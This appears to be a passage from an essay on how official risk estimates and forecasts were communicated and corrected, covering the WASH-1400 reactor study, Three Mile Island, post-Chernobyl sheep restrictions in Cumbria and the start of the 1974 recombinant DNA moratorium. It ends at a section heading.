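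Wellock (2021), the regulator's historian, recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the AEC polled experts on how likely a major reactor accident was and settled on about one in a million per reactor per year. The AEC also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. Bartel (2016) writes in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* that some experts refused to give a number because they thought doing so would make people believe such a number could be calculated. This was candid, but it left readers with a vivid death toll without a probability that anyone would vouch for, and opponents of nuclear power quoted the death toll for years.

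In 1964 the congressional committee that oversaw atomic energy asked for an update, hoping that newer safety systems would lower the damage estimates. The estimates rose because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material. The AEC then tried to put the damage in perspective by estimating the probability of a major accident. One calculation, based on limited operating experience, gave an upper limit of one major accident per 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). With 1,000 reactors, that limit still allowed for two major accidents a year. Another method, which relied more on judgment, gave odds between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC's staff decided that the estimates were useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

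The AEC also refused to give the update to antinuclear groups or to Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska, who asked for it in 1970. It promised Gravel a new study instead. In 1973 a lawyer for the antinuclear groups threatened to sue, and the AEC concluded that it had to release the update, which gave a worst case of perhaps 45,000 deaths. By then the new study was under way.

### What the AEC wanted from a new study

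The AEC's leaders told each other fairly openly what they wanted from the new study. Dixy Lee Ray, who became the agency's chairman, called WASH-740 an "albatross around our necks", and the general manager thought the new study would bury it. Commissioner James Ramey added a section comparing nuclear accidents with everyday risks, which later grew into the study's summary. Ramey joked, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," when the commissioners discussed whether to estimate deaths at all.

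The technical staff were more cautious. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to lead the study, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision. But in September 1973, with much of the work still to do, Rasmussen told Congress that he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The next year Ray presented the first results to Congress and compared the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind at poker twice.

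None of this shows that anyone rigged the calculations, and one of the main results was unwelcome. Nuclear experts had long treated a meltdown as a one-in-a-million event. The 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, which surprised even Rasmussen. The AEC's hopes influenced the presentation of the results much more than the calculations.

### How to calculate the odds of something that has never happened

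Congress abolished the AEC, and in January 1975 the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulatory work. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, came out that October after about 60 people had worked on it for three years. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power plants, meaning a calculation of how often accidents will happen, based on the failure rates of a system's parts.

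American reactors of the type Rasmussen's team studied had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown. By the rule of three, this record ruled out only rates above 3/200, or about one meltdown per 67 reactor-years. To support a lower figure, the team had to work out how a meltdown could happen and how likely each step was.

The Reactor Safety Study began with event trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches according to whether the electric power, emergency cooling, containment building and other safety systems work or fail. To find how often one path occurs, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the first failure by the probability of each branch that follows. For example, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, this path leads to a meltdown once in 100,000 reactor-years. The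 analyst then adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in a melted core.

The "one time in 100" comes from a fault tree, which starts with the failure of the cooling system and works backward to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. If any one of several faults would be enough, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate when they are small. If two parts must both fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Pumps and valves are common in other industries, so their failure rates are at least roughly known. Analysts can therefore estimate how often a safety system will fail even if nobody has ever seen it fail.

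The multiplication is valid only if the faults are independent. Two pumps that each fail one time in 100 will both fail one time in 10,000, if nothing connects them. But a mechanic who services both pumps may make the same mistake on each. If such a mistake disables both pumps one time in 1,000, the real risk is about eleven times the calculated one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an analyst who overlooks one can easily get a risk estimate that is far too low.

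Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and concluded that the chance of a meltdown was about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty range of one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. With the 100 reactors the team expected by about 1980, the central estimate meant one meltdown every 200 years. The study found that most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactive material or release it slowly into the ground.

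### One in five billion

The public and policymakers mostly read only the report's Executive Summary. It put the chance that a person living near a reactor would be killed by a reactor accident at one in five billion per year, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident and one in two million for lightning. In its estimates, an accident at any of 100 reactors was as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

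The NRC's press release repeated the figure of one in five billion, and the NRC's chairman called the report a "soundly based and impressive work". But the figure for cars, with which it was compared, came from counting more than 55,000 deaths in a single year, while the figure for reactors came from multiplying estimates together for an event that had never happened. The table that listed the two figures gave no error bounds for either. The uncertainty factor of 5 appeared in notes under some graphs.

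The figure also left out most of the people a large accident would kill, because it counted only those who would die soon afterward, mainly from acute radiation sickness. The summary explained this in a footnote to its graphs and discussed cancer separately, saying that the extra cases would be hard to detect among the ordinary ones. The summary gave 3,300 deaths for the worst accident in the study. The Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility's *All About Meltdowns*, a critics' digest of the full study, lists another 45,000 cancer deaths over the following 50 years.

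The summary was also inconsistent. Another of its tables put expected deaths from reactor accidents at an average of two a year among the 15 million people living within 25 miles of a plant. That is an annual risk of one in 7.5 million, more than 600 times the figure of one in five billion. The higher figure probably includes deaths from later cancers, but the summary did not explain the difference.

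### The Lewis review

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for the NRC, held hearings on the report. He then told the agency that many people believed the report gave a misleading impression of certainty and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead offered a technical review of the whole study. It appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, including both critics and defenders of the study.

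Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues spent a year reviewing the Reactor Safety Study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), they praised its method and wanted the NRC to use it more. They thought the study had made the discussion of reactor safety more rational and still gave the most complete picture available of how accidents could happen. But they could not say whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, and were certain only that its error bounds were too narrow.

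Lewis described Rasmussen's overconfidence on television in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure that he had "greatly understated the uncertainty". Lewis believed that Rasmussen agreed.

The review's best example concerns control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when they slide into the core. The team wanted to know how often three neighboring rods would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000, so all three would fail one time in a trillion if the failures were independent. If one in every 100 single failures also disabled the other two rods, all three would fail one time in a million. The team did not know which assumption was closer to the truth, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion.

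Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this method "boggles the mind". Nobody thought the rods would fail completely independently, so one in a trillion was absurdly low, and nothing suggested that the truth lay midway between the two figures on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the two is about one in two million, 500 times the team's answer of one in a billion. The error in the final results was probably much smaller. NRC staff later used a real fault, found during a test in Germany, to estimate how often a reactor's whole shutdown system would fail when needed, and got four to five times the study's figure.

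Other problems made the study look too optimistic. The team had applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without widening the error bounds, although the others had different equipment. The reviewers were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human error added as little risk as the team claimed. But they also found errors that made reactors look more dangerous than they were, and nobody could tell which kind of error was larger. The team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire. It had also smoothed some of its figures in a way that the reviewers called "plain wrong" and that raised the estimated risk.

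Even a later defense of the study, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, concluded that the study's error bars were too small by a factor of 13. It also concluded that the study's average figure was probably 12 times too high, which would make reactors much safer than Rasmussen had said.

The reviewers called the Executive Summary "a poor description of the contents of the report". It did not convey how bad an accident could be or how uncertain the probabilities were. Lewis told the NRC that the summary was written as a public statement that reactors were safe compared with other risks, and that it should never have been attached to the study.

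### The correction of January 18, 1979

The NRC now had to decide how openly to correct what it had said. The NRC transcript *Briefing on Use of WASH-1400 by NRC Staff* (1978) shows staff and commissioners arguing about this on December 14. The staff had searched the agency's old letters and found one that called the summary a "fair and accurate" explanation of the full study in layman's terms. They left such letters out of their draft statement because they preferred not to dwell on the past. When a staff member said that the Lewis review had "a different tone", Commissioner John Ahearne objected that this was not a matter of tone, since Lewis had said that the summary was not a summary of the report.

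Five weeks later the NRC issued a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress along with instructions to the staff. In the statement, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary, accepted that the peer review had been inadequate, and said it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable.

The NRC then told its staff to send the Lewis report and the new statement to everyone known to have received the study, in the United States and abroad. After that, the staff could distribute the study or its summary only with both documents attached. This was a sensible rule and a useful model for correcting other risk claims, because people keep quoting a well-known document long after its authors have changed their minds. By contrast, the British government's chief medical officer renewed an old assurance about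 beef in 1993 without mentioning the new animal experiments.

The agency also ordered a review of past and pending licensing decisions, and of statements by the commissioners, their advisory committee and the licensing boards, to find out how far they had depended on the study's figures. The commissioners would then decide whether that reliance had been justified and whether any rules needed to change. Meanwhile, staff could not use the study's probabilities as the main basis for a regulatory decision. If they compared reactor risks with other risks, they had to show the wide range of uncertainty.

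The correction had weaknesses too. It came more than three years after publication, and only after a congressman had intervened. The instructions gave the staff until June 30 to write new procedures for using risk assessments, but set no deadline for finishing the review of old decisions. The correction was sent to a mailing list that did not include people who had read the figure of one chance in five billion in a newspaper.

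The NRC also did not say what people should believe instead. It had no replacement because Lewis and colleagues had been unable to work out better error bounds in the time they had. It might still have said that a meltdown could be considerably more or less likely than one in 20,000, and that about 300 reactor-years of experience with the largest reactors could rule out only rates above roughly one in 100. That would have been more useful than giving no figure, though less comforting than the old one.

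*The Washington Post* reported that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had called the study "unreliable", and *The New York Times* that the agency had revoked its support. Both were fair as headlines, but the NRC's statement had also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, a point overlooked even inside the agency. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by Wellock, quotes a former official who remembered the decision as having a "chilling effect on the staff".

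### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident began when pumps in one of the plant's cooling loops stopped. A maintenance mistake kept the backup pumps from helping. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as designed, but then stuck open. The control panel indicated that it was closed, so the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing its cooling water, and they later shut down the main coolant pumps. The containment building held, and people nearby received no significant dose of radiation.

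Rasmussen's team had foreseen accidents of this kind. The study had found that small leaks, human error and routine disturbances contributed more to the risk than the sudden break of a large pipe, which had been nuclear engineers' main worry. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was not giving these findings enough weight in its research or its rules. The agency had thus publicized the study's least reliable result, the overall risk, and made too little use of one of its most reliable, the ranking of what was most likely to go wrong. Robert Bernero, an NRC official, made a similar point in 1983, when he said that the industry had become "hung up" on using risk assessment to show that plants were safe enough, at the expense of using it to manage risks.

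The Three Mile Island accident followed so soon that it is hard to tell how the correction itself affected public trust. Wellock writes that public support for nuclear power eroded throughout the 1970s, so neither event began the decline. One politician, Udall, did describe how his own views had changed. At a joint hearing in October 1979, printed as the U.S. Congress' *Report of the President's Commission on Three Mile Island Accident* (1980), he said that before the accident he had been "beginning to accept assurances" that reactors could be made safe enough, since they had run for 400 reactor-years without a fatality, but that he now leaned toward a moratorium on new plants.

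Udall had prompted the Lewis review and received the NRC's correction in person, yet by his own account he was still coming to trust the assurances when the accident happened. The agency does not seem to have lost his trust by admitting the error. He changed his mind when he learned how the industry and its regulators had managed the technology, which is mostly a matter of competence. But he was only one man, and unusually well informed. Members of the public who had heard only that the government's safety study was unreliable, and then that a reactor had melted, may have reacted very differently.

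### How much should one meltdown have changed the estimate?

The accident also shows why error bounds matter. Someone who believed the study's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years might then have learned that one had occurred in about 400 reactor-years, by Udall's figure. How much they revised their estimate would depend heavily on how sure they had been of it.

A probability distribution called the gamma makes the calculation easy, because it treats an existing belief as if it were experience. Someone whose belief is worth *a* meltdowns in *b* reactor-years has an average estimate of *a*/*b*. After seeing *k* more meltdowns in *T* more reactor-years, the new average is

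(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *T*)

The study's own bounds were a factor of 5 either side of its central estimate. If these are the 5% and 95% points of a lognormal distribution, the shape that Rasmussen's team used for nearly everything, the average works out at about 0.8 in 10,000. The average is higher than the middle estimate of 0.5 in 10,000 because the distribution has a long tail of high values. A gamma distribution with the same average and the same spread has *a* = 0.62 and *b* = 7,700. After one meltdown in 400 reactor-years, the new estimate is

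(0.62 + 1) / (7,700 + 400) = 0.0002

or 2 in 10,000. Now suppose that the bounds had been a factor of 30 either way, around the same middle estimate. The same steps give *a* = 0.014 and *b* = 33, and the new estimate is

(0.014 + 1) / (33 + 400) = 0.0023

or about 2 in 1,000.

| Error bounds around 1 in 20,000 | Average before the accident | Belief is worth | Average after the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
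| Factor of 5 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 7,700 reactor-years | 2 in 10,000 |
| Factor of 30 | 4 in 10,000 | 33 reactor-years | 23 in 10,000 |

Both people started with the same middle estimate and saw the same accident, but one now thinks that meltdowns are about ten times as frequent as the other does. Part of the gap existed before the accident, because wider bounds raise the average. The rest comes from how much each of them revises the estimate after the accident. Someone who accepts the factor of 5 is treating the study as if it were worth 7,700 reactor-years of experience, nearly 20 times as much as the country had, so one real meltdown changes their estimate only a little. Understated bounds therefore mislead people when the estimate is published, and later make the evidence that could correct it seem less important than it is.

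The factor of 30 is only an illustration, since the Lewis review did not say how wide the bounds should have been. The gamma distribution is also only a rough substitute for the lognormal when the bounds are this wide. Using the lognormal itself lowers the answer for the wide bounds to about 1 in 1,000, which is still roughly six times the answer for the narrow bounds.

Wide bounds do not guarantee a better estimate, though. Since 1979 American reactors have run for about 4,500 more reactor-years without another meltdown. At a rate of 2 per 1,000 reactor-years, there should have been about nine. Someone who started with the factor of 30 would have become very worried in 1979, then steadily less so, and would now estimate about 2 per 10,000. Someone who started with the factor of 5 would now estimate about 1 per 10,000. Wider bounds let a person learn quickly from good news as well as bad,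 and after enough experience it hardly matters which bounds they started with. Some of the improvement in safety is also due to the accident itself, because the NRC and the industry changed how they ran the plants.

### The study's later reputation

The Three Mile Island accident restored the standing of WASH-1400. The official investigations called for more use of risk assessment, and by 1982 the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described it as important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. The NRC's next big study of reactor risks fixed one of the main faults that Lewis and colleagues had found, inadequate peer review. The agency issued the study as a draft in 1987, revised it substantially after extensive criticism, and put the second version through two more peer reviews.

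Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group, called WASH-1400 "a tour de force" some 40 years later. Bartel reports that he thought it had missed no important type of accident and that its frequencies were "more or less right". This is strong praise from someone who had signed the critical review, although he had also gone on to run the NRC's research office. It does not contradict what the group said in 1978, because the estimates could turn out to be about right even though the WASH-1400 team had no good reason to be so sure of them.

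Critics kept finding the same overconfidence in later risk assessments. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum 2000), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared plants that were nearly identical. According to their risk assessments, some events at the Callaway plant in Missouri were 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core as the same events at its twin in Kansas. The Watts Bar plant in Tennessee was first estimated to be 13 times as likely to have an accident as its sister plant, then only twice as likely after recalculation. If analysts can get such different answers for plants of the same design, an uncertainty range of a factor of 5 is too narrow for at least some of their estimates.

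Lochbaum also objected that the calculations assumed plants were following the safety rules, even though their owners were reporting more than a thousand violations a year. The British government made much the same mistake when it assumed that slaughterhouses were following the rules.

Outside the United States, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Chernobyl had a very different design, so it is a poor test of WASH-1400. Fukushima is more relevant because its reactors were American-designed boiling water reactors, similar to one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team had studied. An earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. WASH-1400 had identified a total loss of power as one of the most important ways for a core to melt. But it had concluded that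 earthquakes contributed very little to the overall risk, which the Lewis group doubted in 1978. It had also calculated the risk for 100 reactors by adding up the risks of single ones, which did not account for one event disabling the cooling of several reactors, as the tsunami did at Fukushima.

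## A three-week forecast to Cumbrian sheep farmers, 1986

In early May 1986, about a week after the reactor at Chernobyl exploded, rain deposited radioactive caesium on the hills of northern and western Britain. On June 20 the government banned farmers in parts of Cumbria, in northwest England, and north Wales from moving or slaughtering their sheep. Officials told them to expect the ban to last about three weeks. The last restrictions ended on June 1, 2012, almost 26 years later. Hill farmers could check this forecast within a month, whereas nobody could quickly check the American reactor studies because meltdowns are so rare.

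On May 6 the environment secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that the cloud posed no risk to health in Britain. A week later he said that people might regard the incident as over by the end of the week, as the law professor Ari Ezra Waldman (2026) recounts in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*. The official limit for caesium in meat was 1,000 becquerels per kilogram (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, dates the first Cumbrian lamb samples above that limit, at 1,500, to May 13, the day of Baker's second statement. Baker may not have known this, since the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, said that his own officials told him on May 22 of a lamb over the limit, as soon as they heard.

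Jopling announced the ban in the House of Commons (Hansard, 1986). He said the order would run for 21 days and that he would shrink the restricted areas as soon as tests confirmed "the expected fall in levels". He also said that the caesium would diminish before the lambs went to market and that nobody need worry about food in the shops. Brynmor John, speaking for the opposition, replied that he understood the contamination might continue for many years.

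Scotland and Northern Ireland soon had restrictions too. Nisbet gives the initial numbers:

| | Farms | Sheep | Last controls ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1,670 | 867,000 | 2012 |
| Wales | 5,100 | 2,000,000 | 2012 |
| Scotland | 2,900 | 1,358,000 | 2010 |
| Northern Ireland | 122 | 53,000 | 2000 |

These four million sheep were about a fifth of the national flock.

The forecast was roughly right for most of the Cumbrian area. According to Hansard, ministers reported falling levels on July 3 and lifted restrictions on more than 1,200 holdings there, 549 of which kept sheep. On July 24 they released about 280 more. That left fewer than 200 of England's original 1,670 holdings restricted, but the government no longer gave an end date for them.

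The 26 years of restrictions also exaggerate how long the meat itself was a problem. *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas* (Field 2011) reports that by 2011 no Cumbrian sheep had failed a routine test for several years. But a farm stayed under restriction until its whole flock had passed in two consecutive summers, and the inspectors did not have the staff to test every flock. The last controls ended when the Food Standards Agency stopped relying on the old limit of 1,000 becquerels and instead estimated the dose people would actually receive. It estimated that someone who ate a lot of lamb from the worst farm would get 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the legal limit for the public. In *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne 2012), the agency explained that the old limit had never marked the point at which lamb became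 unsafe to eat. Jopling's assurance about food in the shops seems to have held up much better than the forecast to farmers.

### Why the caesium stayed in the grass

A lamb excretes caesium quickly, so the level in its meat halves about every 12 days. A lamb at 1,500 becquerels per kilogram should drop below 1,000 in about a week and reach about 450 in three weeks. When a member of Parliament asked the Welsh Secretary for the half-life, he gave a longer figure, 20 to 30 days. Even if the level took 30 days to halve, the lamb would drop below 1,000 in about 18 days.

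This arithmetic is correct only if the lamb stops eating caesium. The government's scientists expected it to stop because clay binds caesium chemically, so roots cannot take it up. Once rain had washed the caesium off the leaves and into the soil, the new grass would grow clean. Each lamb would get one dose, from the grass that was growing when the contaminated rain fell, and then get rid of it.

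But the Cumbrian fells are mostly acid peat, which does not hold caesium in this way. The caesium stayed mobile, roots drew it up into the new grass, and the sheep ate it again. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, a 1992 paper on the affair, the sociologist Brian Wynne says that scientists had previously measured how deep substances sank in upland soils and how those soils eroded, but not whether caesium stayed available to plants.

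A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *C*₀ be the lamb's starting level, *I* the amount that grass adds each day, and *k* the fraction that the lamb loses each day, which is ln 2/12, or 0.058. After *t* days the level is

*C*(*t*) = *I*/*k* + (*C*₀ − *I*/*k*)e^(−*kt*)

The second term fades, leaving *I*/*k*, the level at which the lamb takes in as much as it loses. With clean grass, *I* is zero and the forecast comes true. If the grass adds 70 becquerels per kilogram of lamb each day, a figure chosen only for illustration, the lamb will be at about 1,300 after three weeks and then settle near 1,200. If the grass adds more than 58 a day, the lamb will not fall below the limit until the grass becomes less contaminated.

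The mistake was in the assumption about the soil, so wider error bounds around the 12-day figure would not have corrected it. The forecasters could have tested that assumption separately by measuring fresh grass on the fells, which should have been nearly clean if they were right. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known about the problem and had warned the government at the time, but Wynne treats the question of who knew what as unsettled.

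*Chernobyl's legacy in food and water* (Smith, Comans and colleagues, 2000) proposed that even the binding of caesium in soil is partly reversible, so some always remains available. It estimated that British restrictions might have to last another 10 to 15 years, over 100 times longer than the original estimate. They lasted another 12 years. This forecast was better than the one in 1986 and included a range, though the change of policy helped determine when the restrictions ended.

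### A date without a plan

The three-week forecast had the virtue that anyone could see whether it had come true, unlike "beef is safe" or "the risk is remote". By the end of July, farmers knew that the forecast had failed on the central fells.

But the government had not said what it would do if contamination did not fall. In his June statement, Jopling explained how areas would leave the restrictions if levels fell, and offered only to discuss compensation for "severe loss in particular circumstances". On July 3 ministers kept the ban on the remaining farms for another three weeks, still awaiting "the expected fall". When the three weeks ended, they said they hoped to devise a way for farmers to move contaminated sheep. The scheme, called Mark and Release, began on August 18, more than eight weeks after the ban. Inspectors held a radiation counter against each sheep and marked those over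 the limit with paint. Farmers could sell a marked sheep to another farm, but nobody could slaughter it until its level had fallen.

In the meantime farmers had to decide what to do with their lambs. A three-week ban in June cost them little, because few hill lambs are ready for sale before late August, but a ban lasting into the autumn could ruin them. Hill farms have very little good valley grass and must sell most of the year's lambs before it runs out. Government scientists kept advising them to wait, since they still believed caesium levels would soon fall. According to Wynne, some farmers who took this advice ran up extra costs and then lost their compensation because they had not sold within the set period. Others sold marked sheep at very low prices to lowland farmers, who kept them on clean grass for a while and resold them at a large profit.

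Jopling could have said in June, "We expect to lift the restrictions in three weeks, but we have little experience of caesium in hill soils. If your lambs are still over the limit on July 11, plan for the restrictions to last through the autumn sales, and we will buy or move the sheep you can't feed." A farmer could have used that to decide how much feed to order. It might also have alarmed buyers and lowered the price of lamb from farms that turned out to be clean, which is a serious objection given how many farms came out of the restrictions in July. But the ban had already alarmed people, and a plan limited to farms whose lambs were still over the limit would have given buyers little reason to avoid the others.

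The ministry was also testing too few lambs to settle matters quickly. About 400,000 lambs lived in the Cumbrian area, and staff were testing 100 to 200 a week. Even if all 200 had passed, the proportion over the limit could, by the rule of three, still have been as high as 1.5%, or 6,000 lambs. That calculation assumes a random sample, and readings differed over short distances on a single farm.

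### What Wynne heard from the farmers

Wynne argues that the farmers came to distrust the scientists because of how they judged the people who spoke for the science, not simply because they failed to understand it. The farmers based their judgment on evidence that the scientists did not think relevant.

Some of that evidence came from how scientists handled uncertainty. They had first said that the fallout would have no effect, then that the effect would be brief, and had not admitted to a serious mistake in either case. A farmers' union representative said, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future." Farmers also watched the measurements. One described how 13 or 14 sheep failed, the inspector tested them again, and only three did. Someone who has held a struggling sheep still for a radiation counter knows that the reading is approximate, and is likely to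 notice when an official statement sounds more certain than the measurements behind it.

Farmers also saw that the experts knew little about hill farming. One official suggested that caesium levels would fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, which hill sheep do not eat. Scientists also fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would keep caesium out of the animals. Farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open fell would lose condition behind fences and spoil the experiment. Wynne says the scientists later quietly abandoned it for that reason. Their published paper reported weight loss but gave the bentonite itself as a possible cause. The farmers may have been right, but the evidence is less clear than Wynne's main text suggests.

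Windscale, the nuclear plant now called Sellafield, stands on the coast below the restricted fells. One of its reactors caught fire in 1957. Farmers nearby had to pour away their milk for several weeks, and the authorities kept much about the accident secret for decades. When Wynne's interviewers asked farmers why they doubted that the caesium came from Chernobyl, many began talking about 1957. The interviewers came to realize that this was an answer to their question, though they had first taken it for a change of subject. The farmers doubted what the authorities said about the caesium because of how the authorities had treated them over the fire.

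The scientists had good evidence for attributing the contamination to Chernobyl. Fresh Chernobyl fallout contained about two parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while older material from Sellafield contained about ten to one, because caesium-134 decays much faster. Jopling told Parliament in June that the ratio in the lambs matched Chernobyl and was "not characteristic of anything to do with Sellafield". Officials later accepted that only about half of the observed caesium came from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. This partly supports the farmers, but farms in Scotland and north Wales were also restricted, which shows that heavy rain from the Chernobyl cloud could cause the problem far from Sellafield.

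When farmers asked for measurements taken on the fells before 1986, the ministry could offer only data from the coast. Nisbet confirms that nobody had tested the nearby uplands. The farmers could see two explanations. Either the ministry was hiding results, which would be a failure of honesty, or it had never looked, which would be mainly a failure of competence. Wynne found farmers who believed both that the scientists had known all along how long the caesium would last and that they were too arrogant to see their own ignorance. These beliefs contradict each other, but they suggest that a badly failed forecast can make people lose trust in both a speaker's competence and honesty, especially when they already have a reason to suspect a cover-up.

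### How much the interviews can show

Wynne's team did more than 50 interviews of one to two hours each, with farmers and their wives, officials, scientists and others, and also attended markets and public meetings. This is good evidence of how people reasoned, but it can't show how many farmers thought this way, and the paper does not explain how the team chose whom to interview. Nobody measured the farmers' trust before the forecast failed, so researchers can't separate the effect of the failure from that of losing money or living near Sellafield. Many farmers also had relatives working at Sellafield and would not voice their suspicions to journalists, so a survey might have recorded them as having no opinion.

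In *Woolly thinking in the field* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of a book that Wynne had co-edited, the biologist Lewis Wolpert asked whether the Cumbrian story was "much more than a typical local authority conflict", and why there were no interviews with scientists. The second objection does not fit the 1992 paper, which lists scientists among those interviewed, though nearly everyone it quotes is a farmer. The first is stronger, because farmers will probably resent officials who stop them from selling their lambs, however well those officials explain the science.

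Farmers went on distrusting the ministry but trusted the Institute of Terrestrial Ecology, so they were not rejecting scientists in general. The institute, a research body with a laboratory in Cumbria, was also telling farmers about caesium, and its reputation among them for being open about what it did not know supports Wynne's argument. But its staff also lived nearby, listened to farmers and had not imposed the ban, and any of these could explain the difference just as well as its openness.

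The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans accept that the farmers had something to contribute, but worry that if scholars dissolve the boundary between experts and the public, they leave no grounds for deciding who should take part in a technical decision. Collins and Evans would separate expertise from political rights. On their view, the scientists should have listened to the farmers about sheep because the farmers were experts on sheep, whether or not they had formal qualifications. That seems right, but it also means the farmers could have corrected only mistakes within their expertise. They could have told the ministry that its advice to keep lambs on valley grass was unworkable, but they could not have learned from grazing sheep how caesium behaves in peat.

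Testing eventually won back some of the trust the forecast had lost. Farmers helped the inspectors and discussed the readings with them, and Nisbet, who worked on the restrictions, thinks this restored some of their dignity, although their mistrust of central government lasted. When the Food Standards Agency proposed to end the tests in 2011, some farmers, mostly Welsh, objected. They accepted that the lamb was safe but feared shoppers would not believe it without the tests.

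### Waldman's lessons for technology policy

Waldman uses the case to argue about who should advise governments on technology, including AI. He also discusses an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. In both cases, he says, officials listened to physicists about a problem that also involved weather, soil and people's working lives. He asks whether knowing how to code should give someone priority in making AI policy, and wants governments to also hear from labor organizers, community advocates and others.

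The Cumbrian case supports him. The government needed advice from at least a soil chemist and a hill farmer, but someone who knew only how fast lambs excrete caesium could not have known that anything was missing.

Waldman also argues that experts go wrong by reducing an indeterminate world to numbers, and that policymakers should therefore err on the side of precaution. The sheep are a weaker example of that. Scientists can measure whether caesium stays mobile in peat, and they did. The forecast failed because they had based it on the wrong kind of soil. Waldman also writes that caesium levels dropped "nowhere", although ministers freed most of the Cumbrian holdings within five weeks after finding lower levels in parts of the area. The ban was itself a precaution that protected people who ate lamb, but the hill farmers bore much of the cost, and more caution about the meat would have cost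 them more.

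## Recombinant DNA: scientists warn first and relax the rules later, 1973 to 1983

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments with a new technique for combining genes. Nobody had been hurt, and the biologists had no evidence that anyone would be. British officials, by contrast, had called the risks from beef and fallout small before they knew enough to say so. The biologists drew up strict rules, and within a few years many of them were relaxing the rules and saying they had worried too much.

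### "A bug that grows in your gut"

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different sources. Bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs, and in 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated one that leaves "sticky" ends. Any two pieces of DNA cut with this enzyme will stick together, whether they come from a virus, a frog or a person. A researcher can splice a frog gene into a plasmid, a small ring of bacterial DNA, and put the plasmid into a bacterium, which then copies the frog gene every time it divides.

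The main worry was that the bacterium was usually *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters and had contaminated some early polio vaccine. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned Berg to object. According to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), Pollack told him to use a virus that did not grow in "a bug that grows in your gut". Berg consulted other colleagues and shelved that part of the experiment.

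The altered bacterium could cause the imagined disaster only if it escaped from the laboratory, survived among the bacteria already in someone's gut, kept the foreign gene, did harm with it, and then spread to other people. In 1974 nobody had good estimates of how likely any of these steps was, so biologists could not say whether the risk was remote or serious.

The technique was also becoming very easy. Berg recalled in Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) that scientists kept telephoning him for materials, and that some described "some kind of horror experiment" they had hardly thought about. In June 1973, after Boyer described his results at a meeting in New Hampshire, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy turned to Berg, who drafted the 1974 letter with a small group.

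The letter asked scientists to defer two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other viruses. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting. The moratorium was voluntary, but *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that everyone observed it.

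### Who was in the room

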